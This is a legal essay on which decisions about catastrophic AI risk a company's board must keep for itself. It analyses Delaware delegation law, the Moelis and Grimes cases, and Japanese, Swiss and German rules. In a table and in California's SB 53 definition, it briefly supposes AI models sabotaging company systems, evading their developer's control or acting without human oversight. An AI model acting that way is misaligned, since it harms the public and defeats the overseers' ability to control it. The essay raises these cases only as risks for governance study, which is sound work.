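# Which decisions about catastrophic AI risk a company's board must keep for itself

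## Boards, managers and the decisions at stake

A corporation can act only through people, and corporate law determines which people may act for it. Usually, a board of directors holds the power to run the company and delegates nearly all of the work to managers. This causes little alarm at most businesses, where a manager's bad decision mainly costs the company money. It is more worrying at the companies that build the most capable AI models, because those models could help someone make a biological weapon or could act harmfully without anyone's instruction, and the people killed might have no connection with the company. Managers at these companies decide when to train such a model, who may use it and when to switch it off. The corporate law of the US state of Delaware governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, so it largely determines whether managers may make all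 of these decisions or the board must keep some for itself.

### How a corporation divides its powers

Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a corporation's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board of directors, so the board must either manage the business itself or direct the people who do. The second option makes a large company workable. Stockholders normally elect the directors, who act as a group. When a majority of the directors attend a meeting, a majority of those present can decide for the board, unless the company's own rules set a different threshold.

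Officers are the senior managers, such as the chief executive. The company's bylaws (its internal rules) or a board resolution sets their titles and duties, and one person can be both an officer and a director. A board committee is a smaller group of directors to which the board assigns some of its work. In a Delaware company formed since July 1996, a committee may consist of one director, and it may exercise all of the board's powers except changing the bylaws and acting on matters that the statute requires to be put to a stockholder vote. When an AI company promises that "the board" will approve a dangerous release, that may therefore mean approval by the full board or by a single director.

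The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a corporation files with the state. Section 102 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* allows a charter to limit the directors' powers, and to require more directors' votes for a given act than the statute does. An AI company could use this to provide, say, that nobody may publish a model's weights without the votes of three-quarters of the board. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training; anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.)

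Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which require them to act for the benefit of others rather than themselves. The State of Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way* divides these into loyalty and care. Loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company, keep their private interests out of its decisions and never break the law for profit. Care requires them to inform themselves before deciding and to read critically what managers give them. Judges enforce the duty of care only in cases of gross negligence. Under the "business judgment rule", they let a decision stand if directors without conflicts of interest made it carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly.

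Directors owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders, which is a problem when the possible victims have no connection to the company. The public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit, partly addresses this problem. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and The Conversation reported that OpenAI's for-profit business became one in October 2025, under a nonprofit foundation.

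The duty to balance these interests leaves directors wide freedom. They meet it if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Outsiders whose interests the directors must weigh have no claim of their own against them, and the company need report on its public benefit only to its stockholders, once every two years. The board of a public benefit corporation may therefore put safety ahead of profit. Whether the board or the managers decide on a release remains open, because the directors, like those of other corporations, may either manage the business themselves or direct others who do.

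Boards have little choice but to direct others, because directors have limited time. Spencer Stuart (2025), an executive search firm, found that S&P 500 boards met 7.1 times a year on average, with a median of six. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports that independent directors spend more than 300 hours a year on the role, up from less than 250 a decade earlier. That is about seven and a half working weeks for pay, accounts, acquisitions and all other board business. In another Spencer Stuart survey, directors of private companies averaged only 150 hours.

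An AI company's board could meet at short notice to approve a model, but its members lack the time to understand what they would be approving. Delaware directors can meet by telephone, or act without a meeting if all of them consent in writing or electronically. The pace of releases makes the lack of time worse. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the gravest risks from its models, more frequent releases were already one of the reasons for changing how it tests them.

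Delaware law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from officers, or from experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Lipton, Cain and colleagues go further in *Risk Management and the Board of Directors*, a law-firm memorandum, and advise that boards "cannot and should not be involved in day-to-day risk management".

### Three meanings of "non-delegable"

A board delegates when it lets someone else decide or act but keeps the power to supervise and to take the decision back. "Non-delegable" can mean any of three things, which have very different consequences.

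Keeping a decision can mean that the board stays responsible for it while other people do the work, an arrangement called retained responsibility here. *Delegated Authority*, a guide from the NACD, an association of US company directors, says that a board may delegate widely but must keep assessing whether its reliance on managers is reasonable and whether it can trust the information they provide. For example, under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for a model, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. The directors need not decide on any release themselves, but they remain answerable for whether the process works.

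"Non-delegable" can also describe a reserved decision, which the board itself must make and a manager cannot validly make. Delaware law reserves fairly few decisions, chiefly the largest corporate acts, such as mergers and changes in capital structure, but a company can add its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a research organisation's analysis of Anthropic's safety policy, the company committed to getting approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when the argument for going ahead with a model rests partly on marginal risk. The Trust is an outside body that helps choose the directors, and marginal risk is the risk that the model adds to what rival models already pose. A rule like this is weaker in a company policy than in a statute or a charter, because whoever can amend the policy can also remove the rule.

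The word can also mean that the board may not sign its power away to an outsider. A board that gives up a power so completely that it can no longer exercise its own judgement has abdicated. For example, an AI company short of computing power might agree to let its cloud supplier alone decide, for ten years, when each new model goes on sale. Laster, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, wrote in a case about a company's agreement with a stockholder that when market practice conflicts with section 141(a), "the statute prevails". But the Delaware Code now allows a corporation to make contracts with current or prospective stockholders "notwithstanding" that section, so an investor may be able to get by contract a power that a company that is only a supplier could not.

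The argument about catastrophic risk depends on which of these a rule is. Suppose that a chief executive releases a dangerous model without consulting the directors. If the board has only retained responsibility, the release did not have to come before it, however strictly the rule is worded. The release is valid, and the legal question is whether the directors had tried in good faith to set up a system that would warn them. If release was a reserved decision, the chief executive had no authority to make it. A ban on abdication does not help, because the board did not give away any of its authority.

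### Catastrophic risks and irreversible decisions

A catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties, or of damage on a comparable scale, from a single incident or chain of events. California put figures on the idea in SB 53, a 2025 law that also requires large AI developers to publish how they govern such risks. In the statute's text, as it appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model (one trained with a very large amount of computing power) will materially contribute to either of two results:

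- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

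Serious injuries count on their own, so an incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would qualify. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with SB 53, omits serious injuries and gives the threshold as "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage.

The number 50 is also arbitrary. An earlier version of the bill used 100, according to a California Assembly analysis. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set a far higher threshold for "severe harm", which it defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer document, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. An accident that killed 200 people would thus be a catastrophe under Californian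 law but fall well short of "severe harm" under the 2025 policy. A promise to take catastrophic risks to the board therefore means little unless we know which threshold applies.

Irreversibility is separate from catastrophic harm. A decision is irreversible if nobody can later undo its effects, and the standard example is publishing a model's weights. Once strangers have copied the file, the company cannot recall the copies, repair a flaw in them or stop users from removing the safeguards. Publishing a weak model's weights is still irreversible, but it is harmless. A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property, on the other hand, could meet California's definition even if the victims restored their systems and recovered their losses within a year.

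SB 53's definition contains no test of reversibility. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a partial one. The company would track a danger most closely only if the harm was severe and also "instantaneous or irremediable", so a sudden harm met the second condition even if it could be repaired afterwards.

Irreversibility may be the more important of the two properties in dividing work between boards and managers. Delegation is acceptable largely because the board can reverse a manager's decision. If the decision is irreversible, the directors will be too late to change it when they next meet.

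### Which decisions carry these stakes

At least seven kinds of decision in an AI company could contribute to a catastrophe. The company can reverse some of them much more fully than others.

| Decision | How it could end in catastrophe | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | The model gains dangerous abilities that nobody predicted, or a thief takes it | Mostly. The company can stop the run and delete the model, if no copy has left |
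| Testing dangerous abilities with safeguards off | The model causes harm outside the test environment | It can end the test, but cannot undo what the model did outside |
| Internal deployment (use inside the company) | The model sabotages the company's systems or escapes its control | Yes, as long as the company still controls the model |
| Public release on the company's own servers | Users obtain help with a weapon or an attack | It can cut off access, but users keep what they learned |
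| Publishing the weights | Anyone can run the model without safeguards | No |
| Weakening the safety framework | Later models go out under a lower standard | It can restore the text, but not always recall the models |
| Stopping or withdrawing a model | The company acts too late, or not at all | Yes. It can restart the model if the alarm was false |

Training and internal deployment belong in the table even though no customer uses the model at those stages. SB 53's definition covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development once a model reached a "Critical" capability threshold, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. At that point OpenAI undertook to halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate. A board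 that first hears of a model when it is ready for sale has missed several of the decisions in the table.

A change to the safety framework affects every later decision about releasing a model, though it can look like paperwork because it does no immediate harm. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI dropped an earlier promise not to release any model above "medium" risk. It would now consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. If directors vote only on individual models, they will be applying a standard that someone else may have lowered.

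When a company may need to stop or withdraw a model, the danger lies mostly in failing to do so, because a model stays in service by default. A rule that reserves releases for the board does not cover managers who see a warning sign in a model already in use and carry on as before. Unless someone is required to report that warning to the directors, they may never learn that there was a decision to make.

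## What a Delaware board may not give away

Section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law gives the board nearly all the power in a company and lets it delegate nearly all of that power. It does not require the board to keep any of these seven decisions for itself. Judges developed most of the limits on delegation in disputes about mergers, takeovers and chief executives' contracts.

### What section 141 reserves

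Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, puts the board in charge "except as may be otherwise provided" by the statute or the company's charter. If a charter gives some of the board's powers and duties to another person, that person holds them instead. An AI company's charter could let a safety council decide on every release and leave the directors no say, but without such a clause the decision belongs to the board.

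The section has no list of decisions that officers may not make. The nearest thing to one is section 141(c), which keeps bylaw changes and matters for a stockholder vote out of the hands of committees. An older version of the rule, for companies formed before July 1996, spells out the main items:

- amending the charter;
- adopting a merger agreement;
- recommending the sale of all or substantially all of the company's assets;
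- recommending that the company dissolve.

Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching text, says a board may delegate "almost all of its authority" to committees. The powers it must keep all concern the company's legal form, ownership or existence. They do not include the decision to release a product, however dangerous the product. An AI company would normally need its full board to adopt a merger agreement with a tiny rival, but section 141 does not require a board vote to publish the weights of its most capable model.

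Judges have added a few items, and Laster (2024) collected the cases in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, a ruling on an investment bank's agreement with its founder. In a 2018 case, the court treated the choice of a chief executive as a core function of the board. In *Clarke* (1969), a board had authorised its president and secretary to decide whether to sell all the company's assets, and on what terms, as long as the price exceeded a minimum. The court held this invalid because the officers' view of what was best for the company might differ from the directors'. In *Field* (1949), the court held that directors could not let an appraiser fix the value of property the company was to receive in exchange for new stock.

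These judge-made rules were about money from the start, and the legislature has since relaxed some of them. A board may now set the price of new stock by reference to facts outside its own resolution. After a 1994 ruling against a similar arrangement in a merger, the legislature allowed such arrangements in mergers too.

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on information from officers, committees and experts, but it does not authorise directors to let those people decide. A director who reads the safety team's report, believes it and votes for release has still made the decision. In a 2001 merger case, the court accepted a board's use of a financial adviser because the adviser only recommended the exchange ratio and the directors chose it. The law does not require directors to repeat the safety team's tests, which partly answers the objection that they know too little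 about AI to vote on a model.

### When delegation becomes abdication

The test for abdication goes back to *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956). Six stockholders who could together name eight directors, a majority of the board, agreed that the eight would vote as a block. If seven agreed on a question, all eight had to vote that way, and if seven could not agree, an arbitrator would decide. The Court of Chancery struck the arrangement down because it would not enforce agreements that remove from directors "in a very substantial way" their duty to use their own best judgement on management matters. An appeal court later decided the case on another ground, but the Delaware Supreme Court has repeatedly endorsed the test.

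In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court considered whether a board had given away its duties in a chief executive's employment agreement. James Donald ran DSC Communications, a Texas maker of telecommunications equipment. His 1990 agreement made him responsible for the company's "general management", and he reported to the board. If he judged in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably with his work, and the board did not remedy this after he gave notice, he could treat himself as dismissed without cause. The company would then owe him his salary (more than $650,000 in 1992) and an average of his best bonuses for the rest of the term, about six and a half years, as well as medical cover for life and other benefits. A stockholder named Grimes argued that the board had in effect handed its job to Donald, and demanded that it cancel these terms. The board refused,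 and Grimes sued.

Chancellor Allen, who decided the case in the Court of Chancery in 1995, considered two ways a board might abdicate. It might do so formally, by binding itself not to act. DSC's board had not done this, because the directors remained free to interfere, although the company would have to pay if they did. A board might also abdicate in effect, if the payment was so large that no board could afford it. Allen was willing to assume that this could happen, but the payments came to at most $20 million, and Grimes had not alleged facts to show that a company of DSC's financial strength could not bear them. Allen dismissed the claim, though he called the clause "ill-conceived".

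The Supreme Court agreed in 1996. It pointed out that every business decision limits later ones. A board that has decided to make bricks has less freedom to make bottles, but it has not abdicated its authority. The court also held that a stockholder may bring an abdication claim directly, rather than on the company's behalf. The 2023 *Politan* case shows what too large a payment might look like. A chief executive stood to receive as much as $1 billion if new directors took a third of the board's seats, which meant two people, and the court in that case let the claim go forward.

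Whether a Delaware board may delegate a decision depends on whether the directors can take it back. In 1992 a court saw no improper delegation where a board had hired a firm to manage the company's investments and could fire it at any time. In *Bally's* (1997) a management company had "uninterrupted control" of a casino that was the corporation's only asset, and the directors could end the contract only if a lawyer advised that keeping it would breach their duties. The court let the claim of improper delegation proceed because a lawyer would be deciding in the board's place.

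This approach fits irreversible decisions poorly, because the courts have asked whether a board can overrule or dismiss the person who decides, not whether it can undo what that person has already done. *Field* gives some support for extending the law. The court objected that the directors had bound the company before they had seen the appraisal, and a standing authority to publish model weights similarly commits the company before the directors have seen the test results. But the directors in *Field* had promised to accept the appraiser's figure, whereas a board that has merely authorised its chief executive to publish can still step in until the moment of publication. A court would therefore have to stretch the precedent to cover that board.

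### Moelis and section 122(18)

Most of the earlier agreements took one or two powers from a board, but Ken Moelis's agreement with the investment bank he founded took almost all of them. The bank signed it with him and entities he controlled in 2014, the day before its shares began trading publicly. The board needed his written approval in advance for 18 kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, appointing or removing senior officers, and adopting the annual budget. When the court ruled on the agreement, he owned about 6.5% of the equity but held 40.4% of the votes through special shares.

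Laster drew a two-stage test from the older cases. A court first asks whether a contract is part of the company's internal governance, meaning the division of power within it, or an ordinary commercial deal such as a loan or a supply agreement. Commercial deals raise no problem under section 141(a), even though they limit what the board can do. If the contract concerns governance, the court applies the *Abercrombie* test. Moelis's agreement was clearly about governance, and it left the board able to do almost nothing he opposed. The company argued that Moelis held only vetoes. Laster replied, quoting a law professor, that "the power to review is the power to decide". But he observed that Moelis could have obtained most of these rights lawfully by putting them in the charter.

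The distinction matters for AI companies because they depend on a few suppliers of computing power. A promise to buy chips from one firm for ten years is commercial, however costly it becomes. But a clause that gives a cloud supplier sole control over release dates looks more like the contract in *Bally's*, which handed over the running of the business.

The ruling alarmed companies that had made similar agreements. Three months later, legislators responded with a bill that took effect on August 1, 2024. The new section 122(18) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a company contract with current or prospective stockholders to do a specified thing, not to do it, or to do it only with the consent of named persons or bodies. A court will not enforce a term against the company if the term conflicts with the charter or would be unlawful in a charter.

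The new section could be used for or against caution. An investor in an AI company could bargain for a promise that the company will never publish a model's weights, or for a promise that it will. Although the section lets boards sign away power, it also lets a contract require the board's consent. An investor worried about safety could therefore insist that the directors vote before the company releases any model past a given capability threshold. Such a term would reserve those releases for the board's decision, and the investor could sue if the company ignored it.

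The amendment did not apply to pending lawsuits, so the Moelis appeal went ahead. On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling without deciding whether the agreement had violated section 141(a). Traynor (2026), in *Moelis & Company v. West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, wrote for the court and relied on the difference between void and voidable acts. An act is void if the company could not lawfully do it by any means. It is voidable if the company could have done it properly but did it the wrong way, and stockholders can cure the defect by approving the act. The pension fund identified no mandatory rule that would have kept Moelis's rights out of the charter, so the agreement was at most voidable.

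That finding decided the case, because the defence of laches can bar a challenge to a voidable act. The defence applies when a claimant's unreasonable delay has harmed the other side. The court used a three-year limit as a guide, counting from the signing of the agreement, and the fund had waited almost nine years.

Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026), a law firm's note, says the court also avoided the substance of section 122(18), so the higher court has neither approved nor rejected Laster's two-stage test. Cooley, another law firm, expects in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) that the ruling on delay will make such challenges harder in practice. This is a particular problem for AI companies, because a young company might sign away control over releases years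 before it has a model dangerous enough for anyone to care. By then, it may be too late for a stockholder to challenge the contract as written.

### One release, four possible decision-makers

Suppose a model has passed a capability threshold in the company's safety framework, and somebody must decide whether to release it. The charter does not mention releases.

A board can give this decision to the chief executive with a one-line resolution. Under section 122(5) of the Delaware Code, any authority a company gives an officer or agent is subject to section 141(a), so the *Abercrombie* limit applies. A resolution that the directors can repeal at any time stays within that limit because they can still use their own judgement. The delegation would be legally doubtful if the chief executive's contract promised sole control over releases and made it ruinously expensive for the board to interfere.

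*Clarke* is the best precedent for the view that the board must decide on a dangerous release itself, but it concerned a sale of all the company's assets, which the statute expressly treats as a matter for the board and the stockholders. The argument for extending it is that officers and directors may disagree about what is best for the company, and a release that could contribute to thousands of deaths is surely no less important than a sale of assets. A lawyer could also cite a 1979 ruling that directors may not delegate duties "which lay at the heart of the management of the corporation". However, Laster describes the forbidden delegations as those where the statute or earlier case law already requires the board to act, and none of the cases he gathers treats a product's danger as a reason to require board action.

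Directors who hand over the decision and then stop paying attention run a different risk, that of being held liable for their own conduct. In 2003 the Court of Chancery let a claim proceed against Disney's directors, who had allegedly left an executive's pay to the chief executive without exercising any judgement of their own. The *Caremark* cases on the duty to oversee risk also concern directors' own conduct. Neither kind of claim requires directors to make every release decision themselves.

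A board committee is legally the safest body to which a board can delegate the decision to release a model. Release requires neither a change to the bylaws nor a stockholder vote, so a committee may decide it with the full authority of the board. Unless the company's own documents provide otherwise, the Delaware Code also lets the committee delegate the decision to a subcommittee. Section 141(c) doesn't prevent a chief executive who sits on the board from being the only member of either body. The company could then truthfully report that a board committee had approved the release. The law lets committees act for the board because their members are directors, with directors' duties, whether or not they are independent of the managers who want to ship the product.

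Whether a board may hand a decision to an outside trust or council depends on how it does so. The board may take the outside body's advice, and it may adopt a policy of seeking that body's approval if the directors can change the policy when they like. Anthropic's commitment to obtain its Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval for some releases therefore raises no problem under section 141(a) as long as the board can amend it. A binding contract with a council that owns no stock would divide power within the company, so it would count as governance under Laster's test. If the contract removed the directors' judgement on releases altogether, it would probably violate section 141(a).

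The company could avoid that result in two ways. It could put the council's power in its charter. In 1966 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a charter clause that let a company's general counsel break deadlocks on the board. Or it could sign a contract under section 122(18), which also makes it easy for a founder to control a board. The other party to the contract must be a current or prospective stockholder, but the section does not require the body that gives consent to be one. On that wording, an investor could bargain for an independent safety council to hold a veto.

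The hardest case is an AI system that acts without human involvement. It might read a new model's test results, compare them with the safety framework and release the model to customers. Section 141(b) requires every director to be a natural person, and committees consist of directors, so software cannot hold the board's power as a director or committee member. The section does not mention software that carries out a decision on the company's behalf. It is also unclear whether section 141(e) protects directors who rely on such a system, since it covers reports from officers, employees, committees and any other "person" with expert competence. The system's output would probably fall within those words if an officer checked it and presented it to the board, but it would not if the system reported to nobody.

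The scholarship on this question is argument, not settled law. Kahl argues that directors may delegate operational functions but must remain responsible for the criteria by which a company frames, ranks and supervises its actions. Kahl derives this limit from section 141(a) and *Grimes*, and expects disputes over automated decisions to reach the courts mainly as claims that directors failed in their oversight.

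Kahl's criterion would distinguish a program that applies the board's criteria from one that uses its own, even if the two look alike from outside. If the directors have approved fixed test scores above which no model may be released, a program that applies them is carrying out the board's judgement, much as a merger price can follow from a formula that the board has adopted. If the system itself weighs the danger against the commercial benefit, or adjusts the thresholds as it learns, the directors have given up control of the criteria. *Grimes* does not go quite that far. Its test is whether the board can still overrule the decision-maker, and a board that can switch the system off has kept that power, at least formally.

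*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that selects and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. It argues that a responsible director could not authorise such an agent without measures that limit its authority and allow someone to revoke it. The argument rests on negligence law, which expects more precaution against more serious harm, and on the fact that a precaution is available. The paper adds that an agent's unpredictability is no excuse, because a company must foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. It also cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

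Much of the authority Blycha and colleagues cite is Australian and concerns the duty of care rather than the validity of a delegation, so a Delaware court need not follow it. Still, their condition shows the weakness in any defence based on *Grimes*. An agent can publish a file in seconds. If the directors can revoke its authority only after they learn what it has done, they have a formal power to take the decision back but cannot use it in time. The Delaware cases from *Field* to *Moelis* involved appraisers, arbitrators, lawyers, managers and a founder, all slow enough for a board to intervene if the contract allowed it. It is an open question whether a court would look past the formal power to revoke, though Allen's willingness to consider abdication "in effect" gives it a reason to.

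### What "non-delegable" can mean in Delaware

Retained responsibility is the best supported of the three meanings of "non-delegable". In *Grimes*, Allen wrote that the elected board must set the company's goals, approve the strategies for reaching them and monitor progress. A resolution giving authority to a chief executive does not remove that duty. Only the charter can transfer it, by giving the board's powers and duties to someone else. Directors who delegate every release decision therefore remain answerable for the delegation, though not necessarily for the result of each release.

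Courts have struck down few arrangements for violating the ban on abdication, but it has more effect than that suggests because boards draft contracts with it in mind. It has become easier to avoid, however. Most commercial contracts fall outside it, a charter clause can override it, and since 2024 a stockholder can often avoid it through a contract with the company. The ban also protects the board's freedom to decide without requiring the board to use that freedom, so a board can comply without ever discussing a model release.

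The claim that the board itself must decide whether to release a dangerous model has the weakest support. Some other countries' laws list decisions that the board must make itself, but a Delaware company that wants to reserve releases for its board has to write its own rule. A charter clause is the most durable option, because amending it normally requires approval from both the board and the stockholders. A contract with an investor under section 122(18) lasts as long as the investor insists on it. The board can undo a resolution or a safety policy whenever it changes its mind.

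Even a well-drafted rule reserving a decision to the board has limited legal effect once someone breaks it. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Moelis* suggests that a chief executive's unauthorized release of model weights would usually be voidable, not void, because the company could have made the same release properly. The company could therefore approve the release afterwards. If it refused, a court could declare that the chief executive had acted without authority, but could not retrieve the weights. The rule is most useful before the release, when an engineer who can publish the weights can ask to see the board's vote.

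## Reserved decisions and materiality thresholds in other countries

Delaware's section 141 lets a company choose which model releases, if any, go to its board. Japan, Switzerland and Germany set more of the division between board and management decisions by statute, while British companies usually write down their own. These foreign rules show what happens when legislators or companies try to define which decisions are too important to leave to managers, although they do not govern OpenAI or Anthropic as parent companies.

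Suppose an AI company with $50 billion in assets wants to publish the weights of a new model. Preparing the release costs $200,000, or 0.0004% of the company's assets. The safety team estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that the weights will contribute to an attack that kills thousands of people. The chief executive wants to release them without asking the directors.

### Japan: "important" decisions

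Article 362(4) of Japan's Companies Act forbids a board to delegate decisions on "important business execution" to an individual director. According to Monolith Law Office, a Japanese law firm, the aim is to stop particular people from managing the company arbitrarily. The article's examples include buying or disposing of important assets, borrowing large sums, appointing or dismissing managers, opening or closing branches, and setting up internal controls. None of them concerns dangerous products, but the ban also covers important decisions that aren't listed, so it could apply to the release of an AI model.

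*Developments in 1994*, by Osaki and Nakamura, traces this wording to a 1981 reform of the Commercial Code, which governed Japanese companies before the Companies Act. Until then, lawyers disagreed about whether a board could delegate every decision that the Code did not expressly reserve for it. One older ruling, published by the Courts of Japan, allowed a company's articles (its charter) to delegate all such decisions to the representative director. This director has authority to act for the company and is usually its president. Many boards did delegate important business to that director or to a committee of executives, which weakened the boards. The reform reserved important decisions for the board in general terms but did not define "important".

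The leading attempt at a definition came from a dispute over a share sale. On 18 January 1990, the representative director of a company that ran shopping centres sold the company's 121,000 shares in a tea maker for ¥79.86 million without a board resolution. The director also ran the tea maker and was related to the founding family of the shopping-centre company, which was fighting another group for control of that company. The day after the sale, the director lost the post of representative director. Under new management, the company asked the courts to declare that it still owned the shares.

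The Tokyo High Court refused. It accepted that the shares were valuable, but the company had only drawn dividends from them, did not need them for its business and had received a price for them. On 20 January 1994, the Supreme Court of Japan overturned that ruling. It held that a court deciding whether an asset is important must weigh all the circumstances, including:

- the asset's value;
- its share of the company's total assets;
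- the company's purpose in holding it;
- the manner of the disposal;
- the company's past practice with similar disposals.

The shares had a book value of ¥78 million, about 1.6% of the company's total assets of about ¥4,786 million. The court also considered other facts. The shares had no clear market price, so a bad bargain could have seriously affected the company's accounts, and selling them was not part of its ordinary business. The tea maker owned 17.86% of the shopping-centre company, and a few months after the sale it apparently attended a shareholders' meeting and proposed a motion on the election of directors. The board had also voted on earlier sales of shareholdings as small as 4,000 shares.

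The court set no minimum, so 1.6% should not be treated as a threshold. It found the High Court's reasons inadequate and sent the case back without finally deciding whether these shares were important. Osaki and Nakamura nonetheless read the judgment as treating the sale as important. They think the amount was the central consideration and the other factors reinforced it, so even an unusual transaction may fall outside the rule if it is small enough.

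On that reading, the chief executive could argue that a release costing $200,000 is far too small to need a vote. One reply is that the court measured the value of the asset rather than the cost of disposing of it. If the model cost $1 billion to train, that equals 2% of the company's assets, and publishing the weights gives the model away. But the court used book value, and Blycha and colleagues point out that companies record AI systems in their accounts at a fraction of their cost, or not at all. The reply also fails if the company offers the model only through its own servers, because then it has not disposed of anything.

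A better reply is that a release can be important business in its own right, in which case a court need not start from a sum of money. But the 1994 factors all concern importance to the company. The deaths of strangers would count mainly through the lawsuits, prosecutions and lost business that followed, although after a mass-casualty attack these could well destroy the company. A Japanese court could reasonably find that a one-in-a-thousand chance of that outcome is important, but the 1994 judgment does not require it to.

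A chief executive will find it harder to justify skipping a board vote on a release if the board has voted on every earlier release than if it has never voted on one.

A release without the required vote might still bind the company. In an older case about a sale of property, the Supreme Court of Japan held that a deal made without the required board vote is valid unless the other party knew, or should have known, that the board had not approved it. The court treated the missing vote as an internal defect, because the representative director has full authority to deal with outsiders. Osaki and Nakamura note that directors who misjudge what is important may have to compensate the company. The other directors cannot use as an excuse that nobody brought the matter to them. The court held in another judgment that directors must monitor the representative director's conduct of the business generally,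 and must call a board meeting themselves if necessary.

The strict rule applies to companies with a conventional Japanese board. The Companies Act also offers two structures that rely more on outside directors and allow much wider delegation, so that the board can concentrate on supervising the people who make the decisions. In a company with nominating, audit and remuneration committees, article 416 lets the board delegate most business decisions to executive officers. In a company with a single audit and supervisory committee, article 399-13 lets the board delegate most important decisions to individual directors if outside directors form a majority or the articles of incorporation permit it. Under both structures, the board still decides a shorter list of matters, including basic management policy and the design of internal controls. An AI company could adopt one of these structures and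 lawfully leave the release decision to its chief executive.

### Switzerland: duties that a board cannot transfer

Swiss law reserves functions for the board, not transactions of a certain importance. The Code of Obligations, whose formal title is the *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code*, gives the board a list of "non-transferable and inalienable duties" in article 716a. The first five are:

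- the overall management of the company, including the necessary directives;
- the company's organisation;
- its systems of accounting, financial control and financial planning;
- the appointment and dismissal of the people who manage and represent it;
- the overall supervision of those managers, particularly their compliance with the law.

The board's other reserved duties mostly concern the annual report, shareholders' meetings and insolvency. The second paragraph of *Art. 716a*, in force since 1992, allows committees or individual directors to prepare the board's decisions and carry them out, as long as the board ensures they report back properly.

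Day-to-day management is not on the list, and boards generally delegate it, according to *Obligations of the board of directors*, a Swiss government guide on kmu.admin.ch. The law firm CMS adds in its *Legal guide for company directors in Switzerland* that many companies in effect have two tiers, with the board supervising a separate group of managers. Companies often set monetary limits to divide the remaining work. For example, *What are the statutory duties of the Board of Directors*, a guide for founders from startups.ch, describes a finance chief who may spend up to CHF 500,000 alone.

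A limit like that would let the $200,000 release go ahead without any director hearing of it, and article 716a would probably not change this. The board would still have to decide beforehand who may release a model and under what directives, and to supervise whether those people obey the law. A lawyer could also argue that a release capable of destroying the company belongs to its "overall management". This argument would be stronger for the company's first publication of weights than for its tenth, when publishing has become routine.

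A Delaware charter can transfer the board's powers to someone else but, according to startups.ch, a Swiss company's articles cannot authorise the delegation of the duties listed in article 716a. Under article 754 of the Code, directors who lawfully delegate a task can avoid liability for damage the delegate causes by proving that they chose, instructed and supervised the delegate with proper care. They lose this defence if they delegate a duty that the law forbids them to transfer. Even so, the company generally remains bound to outsiders who dealt with its representatives in good faith.

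### Germany: two boards and a compulsory list

A German stock corporation must have both a management board and a supervisory board (Redenius-Hövermann, Strenger and Bernhardt, *Corporate Governance in Germany*). The executives on the management board run the company on their own responsibility. The supervisory board appoints and supervises them, and nobody may be a permanent member of both. The supervisory board's members are the nearest equivalent to a Delaware company's outside directors, so if only the management board voted on the release, the decision would stay with the managers.

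Section 111(4) of the Stock Corporation Act bars the supervisory board from taking over management. But it also requires either the articles or the supervisory board to list the types of transaction that need the supervisory board's consent. The supervisory board may let a committee approve individual transactions, but not draw up the list. Section 111(4) does not specify which types of transaction the list must include. An AI company could list the publication of model weights, or it could list only bank loans and land purchases, in which case publishing the weights would not need consent.

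The Act does set a threshold for transactions with related parties, such as a controlling shareholder. A listed company needs the supervisory board's consent for most of these transactions if they are worth more than 1.5% of its fixed and current assets. For a company with $50 billion in such assets, that is $750 million. The rule is meant to stop insiders from enriching themselves at the company's expense, and it would not apply to a public release.

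Even if the release is on the list, the supervisory board can only veto it. The management board may then ask shareholders at the general meeting to override the veto, which requires three-quarters of the votes cast. The veto does not help if a dangerous model is already in service. The supervisory board cannot take over the decision to withdraw the model, although it can dismiss members of the management board for grave cause.

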